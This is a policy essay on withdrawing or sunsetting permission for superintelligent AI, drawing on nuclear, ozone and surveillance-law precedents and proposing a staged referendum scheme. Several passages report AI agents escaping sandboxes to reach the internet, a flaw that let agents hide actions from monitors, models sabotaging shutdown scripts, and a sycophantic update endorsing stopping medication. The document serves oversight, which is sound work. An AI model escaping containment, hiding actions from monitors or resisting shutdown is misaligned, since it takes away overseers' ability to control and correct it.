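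The Montreal Protocol also shows why a public has to keep checking after a withdrawal. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising again for several years. Other researchers were able to trace much of the increase to eastern China because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted, though scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level until about 2066. Someone secretly running a copy of an AI model would not leave a trace as obvious as a gas in the air.

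In Germany, public opinion changed more than once. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power, and in 2002 their government with the Greens passed a law to end it. Angela Merkel's government extended the power stations' lives in 2010, but reversed its decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. It set the end of 2022 as the deadline, but a gas shortage delayed the last three closures until April 2023. The exit went ahead even though 59% of Germans by then thought it was a mistake, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

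In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the country's nuclear phase-out. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that the added pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. Germany does not expect to choose a permanent site for its nuclear waste before the 2070s.

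The table shows how long successful withdrawals take, not how often attempts succeed, because it leaves out technologies that many people wanted to remove but could not, such as nuclear weapons. Even the fastest withdrawal took 36 years from warning to completion. The companies selling these technologies resisted their removal, but the technologies themselves did not. Withdrawing AI is physically easier, at least while the developer has the only copy, because software on the developer's servers can be deleted much faster.

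### Removing and restoring GPT-4o

A developer can withdraw an update quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, and that users soon complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance, and it withdrew the update about a week later.

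In August 2025 users made the opposite demand. On 7 August OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they had come to think of it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

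GPT-4o had been available for only 15 months when its removal provoked these protests, and the protesters were a small part of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Voters might find it much harder to remove a superintelligent system that people had relied on for twenty years. Still, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to please its customers, without any government order. A company with a stronger reason to refuse could have ignored the protests.

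The April complaints worked because the fault was widespread and easy to make fun of online. Dai and colleagues think social media will miss faults that affect fewer people or are less entertaining. They propose that users should be able to report bad experiences to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them, as American health agencies do for suspected side effects of vaccines. A hospital, for example, could run such a scheme for the software that writes its doctors' notes. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI. Such a scheme would help the public discover that something was wrong, but people can report only what they notice, and a gradual loss of political influence might not feel like a problem with a product.

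### The pauses of 2026

Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic wrote that month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After the September incident in which an agent got limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether.

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it paused, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors,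 which is a weaker claim than that they could not escape.

The public did not learn until 23 October, three weeks after the decision, that training had resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had described weaknesses they found earlier that year in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

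These pauses show that developers can stop work on a dangerous model when they want to. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were sufficient and when to start again. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so outsiders' knowledge of the danger depends at least partly on what OpenAI investigates and chooses to disclose.

### Powers to recall, shut down and destroy

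Governments have begun to claim some power to withdraw AI models after deployment. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a government could keep using a model that companies had to give up.

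In spring 2026 Alex Sobel proposed a more direct power for Britain. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* adds that operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. They could challenge an order in the High Court, and after an incident they could reopen only once they reduced the risk and set up monitoring. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" that would be democratically accountable, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

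The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on the switch against foreign systems, but it is a poor objection to having one for a system that runs in a British data centre, as the example developer's might. Ministers did not rule out every power of this kind. A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

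Britain's dependence on foreign AI also makes a shutdown more harmful. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the shutdown power but thinks it solves only half the problem, because foreign companies could cut off services that Britain needs. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey by the technology company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services in this way. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in October that if the state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, its people cannot control them either.

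Narayan promised better protection against AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power and placed no obligation on developers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause that would also let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalize those that refuse. She complains that Parliament had little time to examine it and fears that more regulation would delay Britain's access to new models. Such a clause would help the government learn about a dangerous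 system more than it would help the government remove one.

Two US congressmen introduced a bill in July to let the federal government shut down AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). The bill was still at an early stage in September.

Both proposed bans on superintelligence go further and provide for its destruction. Under ControlAI's draft of the British bill, a court that convicted a developer would have to order the destruction of the model's weights, training data, code, hardware and research records, including every copy and backup, except anything investigators needed as evidence. Even without a conviction, a minister could order a developer to suspend an activity, or give it an emergency direction lasting up to six months even if it had broken no law. To renew a direction, the minister would have to review the danger again and explain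 the reasons to Parliament. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the American bill would have the new federal agency supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding shutdown commands, from other systems.

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy AI models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures. Confirming that no copy survives is much harder than ordering deletion, and the researchers who built a model still know how to build it after it is deleted.

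The table shows who holds or would hold each power, and which need would probably go unmet if the public tried to use that power to end the example deployment.

| Power | Who holds it | Need that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or withdrawing a model | The developer | Legal power, because the public cannot order it |
| European restriction or recall | European Commission | Physical means, once copies are public or outside the EU |
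| Proposed British shutdown of data centres | A government minister | Physical means against copies abroad, and an alternative for other users of the data centre |
| Emergency direction in ControlAI's draft | The Home Secretary | Knowledge, because the minister must cite evidence of danger that the developer may hold |
| Destruction in ControlAI's draft | A court, after a conviction | Legal power, because the developer had permission |
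| Destruction in the American bill | A new federal agency | Physical means against copies abroad |

A government can use the public powers in the table only in response to a danger, a breach of the rules or a crime. None of them would let people end a deployment because they had lived with it and no longer wanted it. A research participant, by contrast, can stop taking a drug without showing that it is harmful.

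### If the example country changed its mind

Suppose by 2040 many people in the example country want to withdraw. If the same people voted again, just over one in six of the original yes voters would have to change sides to reverse the result. Parliament could then repeal the act with a simple majority, but it would need further laws to delete the weights, settle any compensation claims and keep hospitals open without the system. Germany reached its settlement with the energy companies ten years after it decided to close their power stations early.

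A better act would have dealt with these matters from the start, and even a permission that expired on a set date would need the same provisions. The act could name who may order a withdrawal and let them do so without proof of harm. It could forbid the developer to publish the weights, cap the developer's compensation, and pay ministries and hospitals to keep enough people who can work without the system. An independent body could collect complaints and inspect the system, so that the public did not depend on the developer to report problems.

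Parliament could also require the operators to switch the system off for a day or two each year, extending the exercises in Sobel's amendment. These drills would not prove that a real shutdown would work, because a superintelligent system that recognized a drill might allow it but resist a real shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a program meant to shut them down, and in a few runs did so even after being told to allow the shutdown. The models may only have been trying to finish the maths problems they had been given.

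The drill would be a better test of whether staff can work without the system. If a hospital could not get through one planned day without it, parliament would learn that the country was losing its alternative early enough for doctors and nurses who still knew how to work without the system to teach others.

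## Writing an authorization that expires unless it is renewed

Even if a law named someone who could order a withdrawal, the system would keep running until that person did so. A sunset clause shifts the burden of acting to the system's supporters by ending a law or permission on a set date unless legislators or voters decide to renew it. This renewal is called reauthorization.

The oldest expiring authorization still in use governs Britain's armed forces. After the revolution of 1688, English politicians needed soldiers but feared that a king with a permanent army could ignore Parliament, so the Mutiny Act of 1689 let officers punish mutiny and desertion for only about seven months. Parliament let the power lapse for a few years from 1698, after a war with France ended, and has renewed it almost without a break since. It now passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years and approves a renewal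 order each year in between. If the law lapsed, members of the forces would no longer have an enforceable duty to obey orders.

Like the voters in the example, Parliament was permitting something that might become strong enough to overrule it. But an army consists of people, who would know that their officers had lost their legal powers. A superintelligent system could keep running after its permission ended unless somebody stopped it.

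### What happens if nobody decides

In the European Union, a company needs approval to sell food or animal feed made from a genetically modified crop. The approval lasts ten years, but if the company applies for renewal in time and, through no fault of its own, gets no decision before the approval expires, the approval continues until the authorities decide. A similar delay has kept MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in the fields. The EU approved it for cultivation in 1998, and its maker, Monsanto, applied for renewal in 2007. More than fifteen years later the EU had still not decided, so farmers in Spain and Portugal could go on planting it. Under a rule like this, a government could keep a superintelligent system running by not deciding on its renewal.

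American surveillance law has a different gap, because a court's approval can outlast the statute behind it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. A special court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time. The court had issued new approvals shortly before Section 702 was due to lapse in April 2024, so officials could have argued that the programme was allowed to continue for almost another year without renewal by Congress.

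Strict deadlines also give politicians a way to press for unrelated bills. Texas reviews about 130 state agencies on a cycle of roughly twelve years and closes any that the legislature does not renew. In 2017 legislators ended their regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the deadline to press for other bills, including one on which toilets transgender people could use, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. If hospitals relied on a superintelligent system, a politician could make similar demands before its authorization expired. Parliament could reduce this risk by fixing the date of the renewal vote in advance and forbidding members to attach anything else to it.

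### How long a permission should last

The table shows how often legislators have renewed five well-known temporary laws. Two of them lapsed, and neither has returned in its old form.

| Law | First passed | Usual term | Renewals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline in the British forces | 1689 | One year, now five with yearly orders | More than three centuries of them | In force |
| US ban on some semi-automatic "assault weapons" | 1994 | Ten years | None | Lapsed in 2004 |
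| US Patriot Act power to demand business records | 2001 | A few weeks to four years | About nine, counting stopgaps | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Swiss ban on growing modified crops | 2005 | Three to five years | Five | In force until the end of 2030 |
| Section 702 surveillance | 2008 | Two to six years | Three by 2024, plus two stopgaps | Renewed each time up to 2024 |

The deadlines on Section 702 gave its critics regular chances to change it. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant before officials could search the collected data for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. Without the deadline, the House might never have held that vote.

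The interval between renewals should be long enough to produce new evidence but short enough that the country could still go back. Jefferson's 19 years would be much too long for superintelligence, because a hospital could lose most of the staff who remember the old methods before the first renewal. Rapid progress in AI is another reason for a short interval. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had measured for March 2024 to October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If that pace continued, a five-year permission would cover about as much progress on such tasks as ten years at the earlier rate.

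Very short intervals are not much better. Voters who had to decide every six months would probably stop paying attention, and the inspectors would have little new to tell them.

### The evidence required

Legislators often renew temporary laws without thinking much about them. Britain's income tax, for example, expires every April unless Parliament renews it. Parliament has renewed it since 1842, at first for several years at a time and later every year. The government cannot do without the money, so nobody treats the date as a real chance to abolish the tax.

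Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) defends temporary laws as a sensible way to act under uncertainty, because legislators must reconsider them when they know more. A temporary law is also easier to pass, since sceptics can tell themselves that it will end. But by the time it is due to end, some people depend on it, and they will lobby harder to keep it than most opponents will to remove it. Sofia Ranchordás's comparative study of sunset clauses, *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), stresses evaluation. Unless the law requires someone to assess how it has worked, renewal can become a formality.

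American states offer some evidence for her view. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to schedule its agencies for abolition unless legislators renewed them, and within about five years some 35 others had passed similar laws. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and mostly closed small agencies, and about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas, whose review commission has its own staff, kept its law, and by the early 2020s it had abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more. But Texas may also have abolished more agencies because it had more that nobody needed.

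Evidence of abuse does not always prevent renewal. In 2023 the US government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had improperly searched data collected under Section 702 more than 278,000 times. At the next renewal, Congress kept the programme but tightened the rules on searches.

The developer in the example vote would have a strong incentive to make the system indispensable before the first renewal. It could offer the system to hospitals almost free, then warn voters about the patients who would suffer without it. The act should therefore limit how much essential services can depend on the system, and the inspectors should report on that dependence as well as on safety.

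The act should also make the permission lapse if the inspectors have not reported. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews programmes such as Section 702, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. If a government could silence the inspectors of a superintelligent system in this way and still hold the renewal vote, it would have a reason to do so.

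### Who votes on renewal

Swiss voters imposed the ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, with 55.7% in favour, but parliament has decided every extension since. That is reasonable for a ban that parliament could lift later without much harm. Renewing an authorization of superintelligence means deciding again whether to take a risk that may be permanent, so the electorate that gave the first permission should also vote on renewals.

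Regular renewals also bring new people into the decision. If the first renewal vote took place in 2031 and others followed every five years, Nadia, born in 2090, could first vote in 2111, at age 21. Nobody would have to guess what she wants or speak for her. She might lose the vote, but she would have the same power over the system as the voters of 2026, which is the main thing the example act denies her.

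Renewal helps people in other countries less, because they would still be affected and still have no vote, and it does not help anyone killed before the first renewal.

### What has to stop on the expiry date

French law has rules for keeping a nearly permanent project open to later decisions. France plans to bury its most radioactive waste in clay about 500 metres below ground near the village of Bure. A 2006 law requires the site to stay reversible for at least a hundred years. Under a 2016 law, successive generations must be able either to continue building the site in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and change course. The state must review the project with the public at least every five years, and only parliament can authorize the final closure. In October 2023 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, held that when legislators adopt measures that could do serious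 and lasting damage to the environment, they must preserve later generations' freedom of choice. It upheld the burial scheme, partly because of these safeguards.

Reversibility is still temporary. Each tunnel engineers seal makes the waste harder to retrieve, and once they close the whole site, recovering it would be a huge project. Some engineers also think a site left open for a century is more dangerous than a closed one, because it relies on people to look after it.

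France has already failed to keep a similar promise. In the late 1990s the company Stocamine began storing toxic industrial waste in an old potash mine in Alsace, on the understanding that it could take the waste out again. A fire in 2002 ended the deliveries. Nobody had rehearsed large-scale removal while it was still easy, and the surrounding salt slowly closed in on the tunnels, which made removal dangerous. Workers took out only a small part of about 44,000 tonnes, and the state later decided to seal the rest in the mine.

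A permission for superintelligence could have the same weakness. Its expiry date would have little effect if the operators had to take complicated action to stop the system, especially if the system could influence them. Drafters could instead make the system depend on continuing permission. The chips that run it might need a digital key that inspectors reissue every month, and stop working if nobody reissued it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to check whether people are training new models or running existing ones, with inspectors on site until such mechanisms exist. A renewable key would need similar hardware, and it would not stop copies of the system running on other chips.

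### Why a ban should not need renewal

Sunset clauses are usually a bad idea for bans on irreversible acts. Suppose a ban on superintelligence needs renewal every five years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The ban has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten renewals in fifty years, and it is more likely than not to have lapsed by the seventh, in year 35. It has only a 28% chance of passing all twelve renewals before Nadia's birth. To have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, the ban would need about a 99% chance of passing each vote.

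The Swiss ban has been renewed all five times it came up for a vote, but this is weak evidence about its odds. A ban with a 0.9 chance of renewal at each vote would survive five votes 59% of the time, and one with a 0.7 chance would still survive 17% of the time. The American ban on assault weapons expired at its first renewal date, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it.

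The calculation assumes the votes are independent, which is too pessimistic if countries have lasting attitudes. Suppose there is an even chance that a country is firmly opposed to superintelligence and always renews, and an even chance that it renews with probability 0.8 each time. The first renewal still passes with probability 0.9, but the ban survives all ten votes with probability 0.55.

A lapse would also be harmless if parliament restored the ban before anyone built a system. If a developer built a system during only a fifth of lapses, the chance of going fifty years without one being built would rise from 35% to 82%. But developers would know the expiry date years ahead, and could buy chips, hire staff and plan to start building that day.

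The arithmetic is different for permissions, because a later public can grant again what voters have refused to renew. This advantage depends on whether refusal can still end the deployment. Suppose that voters refuse with probability 0.1 at each five-yearly renewal, and that the chance of a successful shutdown is 0.9 at the first renewal and falls by 10 percent of its value at each later one. Within fifty years, voters would refuse with probability 0.65 but end the deployment with probability only 0.42, so more than a third of refusals would fail to end it. Half of the successful shutdowns would come within about 15 years.

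This arrangement favours the status quo, as someone who wants superintelligence could object, because supporters have to keep winning and opponents do not. The deaths of patients while a ban remains in force are a real loss. But parliament can lift a ban that has no expiry date whenever the evidence justifies it, so supporters can still win, though without the advantage of a deadline.

### Two treaties with dates in them

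The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote.

The countries without nuclear weapons had leverage before that meeting because the five recognized nuclear powers wanted the treaty to continue. In exchange for making it permanent, they obtained disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East, and many of them have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their commitments. Fixed extensions would have preserved that leverage but also given every member a regular opportunity to let the treaty end. Since a lapse could have allowed more countries to build bombs, permanence was probably the safer choice.

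The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The protocol that contains the ban took effect in 1998, and from 2048 any country with full voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can ask for a conference to review it. The conference could adopt a change by a majority that included three quarters of the countries that had such rights in 1991, but the change would take effect only after three quarters of the voting countries, including all of the 1991 group, had ratified it. The mining ban would also have to stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

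The protocol lets members leave in only one case. If the members adopted a change and it had not taken effect within three years, any member could give notice and leave two years later. Even with this exception, the protocol is a much better model for a ban on superintelligence than a renewal every five years, because a later generation can reconsider the ban without letting it lapse through inattention.

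### Review and expiry in the AI proposals

ControlAI's draft of the British bill makes the ban permanent and the emergency powers temporary, which is broadly the right arrangement. Its offences of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system have no end date, whereas a minister's emergency directions lapse within six months unless renewed. But the minister could renew them any number of times without a vote in Parliament. She could also avoid the six-month limit by issuing a suspension notice, which lasts as long as the notice specifies, if she reasonably believed that a developer was likely to break the Act and might contribute to building a superintelligence.

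The same draft requires ministers to review the assessment behind developers' safety precautions and rehearse their emergency plans every six months, but it does not require anyone to review the ban itself. A published report every few years on whether the case for the ban had changed would give its opponents a hearing without putting the ban at risk. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the definition of superintelligence from the bill Sobel introduced. It differs by one word from the definition in ControlAI's draft, so the bill probably follows the draft on expiry too.

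The American bill combines a permanent ban with a pause that ends once the new department has its staff and safety rules. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly filling the posts and issuing weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it indefinitely by leaving a few posts empty. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's announcement that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future", but neither group would vote on ending the pause.

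After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times. Congress could give each approval an end date, as the EU does for genetically modified crops. It would leave out the EU rule that extends an approval when the renewal decision is late.

A permanent ban can also fail because it covers too much. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It adds that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. If that reading is correct, Congress would soon face pressure to repeal the whole ban to save products that people already use. A scheduled review of the definitions, separate from the ban, would reduce this danger. Casar now also wants a narrower bill on AI that designs better AI, to apply "until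 we have better control on the situation", which is another condition that someone would have to decide had been met.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. An earlier Senate bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This is the wrong thing to let expire, because if Congress did nothing, the tests would stop and the AI systems would continue.

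Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, drafted an international agreement to postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. This would help the council respond to new dangers, but it would also let a handful of governments relax the halt for everyone. The agreement could instead let the council tighten the rules by itself but require much wider agreement to loosen them, as in Antarctica.

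Scher and colleagues' agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. A fixed limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to rule out the same systems. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods, which should slow that fall, and would allow the thresholds to change. The American bill also has its secretary adjust the threshold each year. A ban based on a numerical threshold therefore needs regular updates to that number, but the ban itself should not expire unless renewed.

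### A staged clause for the example vote

The example act could divide the permission into stages, each with its own end date. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on its models' intelligence as safety techniques improve. The draft below is similar, but the developer does not decide whether to raise the limit.

| Stage | What the developer may do | Term | Vote needed to begin |
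|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Build and test systems below superintelligence, up to a ceiling set by independent inspectors | Three years | Simple majority in a referendum |
| Sealed test | Build one superintelligent system in one data centre, with no outside users or internet connection | Two years | Two thirds in a second referendum, after a general election |
| Limited service | Use the system for listed purposes, such as designing drugs, with people checking and carrying out the results | Two years | Two thirds in a third referendum |
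| General service | Offer the system to the public from the developer's own servers | Four years | Two thirds in a fourth referendum |

The act would then contain these provisions:

1. Each stage ends on its date. No minister or court may extend it, and a pending application does not extend it.
2. Voters may renew a stage for the same term by a simple majority in a referendum on that question alone.
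3. Parliament may end any stage at any time by a simple majority, without showing that the system is dangerous.
4. Nine months before each vote, inspectors publish their findings on the system's safety, on whether a full shutdown worked during the past year, on whether any copy has left the data centre, and on whether essential services could work for a month without the system. If they do not report, or cannot confirm that the shutdown worked and no copy escaped, the vote does not take place and the stage ends on its date.
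5. The system runs only on chips that need a new key from the inspectors each month. When a stage ends, the inspectors stop issuing keys, except for up to 90 days if hospitals and other listed services need time to switch to other methods and the system is not dangerous.
6. The developer may not publish the weights or move them out of the data centre.
7. After a stage ends, the inspectors keep one sealed copy of the weights offline for two years and then destroy it, unless voters have permitted the stage again. They may destroy it sooner if they cannot keep it safe.
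8. Removing an end date, or lengthening a term, takes two thirds in a referendum.

Moving to a new stage takes two thirds of the votes because each step makes the decision harder to reverse. Renewing a stage takes only a simple majority, since otherwise a third of the voters could end a service that most people wanted and that had passed its inspections. In the example referendum, the 60% majority would have authorized only the preparation stage. The developer could have spent three years proving that it could contain and shut down weaker systems, and voters could have used what it learned.

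Keeping a sealed copy of the weights for two years is a compromise. Destroying them at once would make the refusal harder to reverse, though the developer could train the system again. As long as the copy exists, a thief or a hostile government could steal it. Two years gives voters time to reconsider after one bad campaign, but a country that doubts its own security should choose a shorter period.

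If every stage ran its full term, the public would wait seven years for general service, two years longer than in the earlier worked example. The terms are maximums, so a developer with good evidence could ask for an earlier vote, though the sealed test would still have to wait for the general election. Patients who expected the system to cure them might still find this too slow and could argue for shorter terms. The third stage would let them benefit from new drugs before the system was open to everyone.

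A rival abroad could overtake the country during those years. The draft's only answer to this is an agreement between governments. A country that followed the draft on its own might become less safe if the rival's system was dangerous.

The draft also cannot make the second stage safe. The incidents of 2026 involved systems that developers thought they had isolated, and a superintelligent system might escape from a sealed data centre or persuade an inspector to issue a key. The remaining dates would then have no effect. Voters should therefore hesitate most over the referendum that permits the sealed test, even though the public could not yet use the system.

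The last provision is the easiest to evade. In a country like Britain, where one parliament generally cannot bind the next, a later government could repeal the whole act with a simple majority and replace it with a permanent permission. A written constitution could make that harder. Otherwise the draft depends on voters noticing a proposal to remove the dates, which is more likely if they have already voted on them several times.
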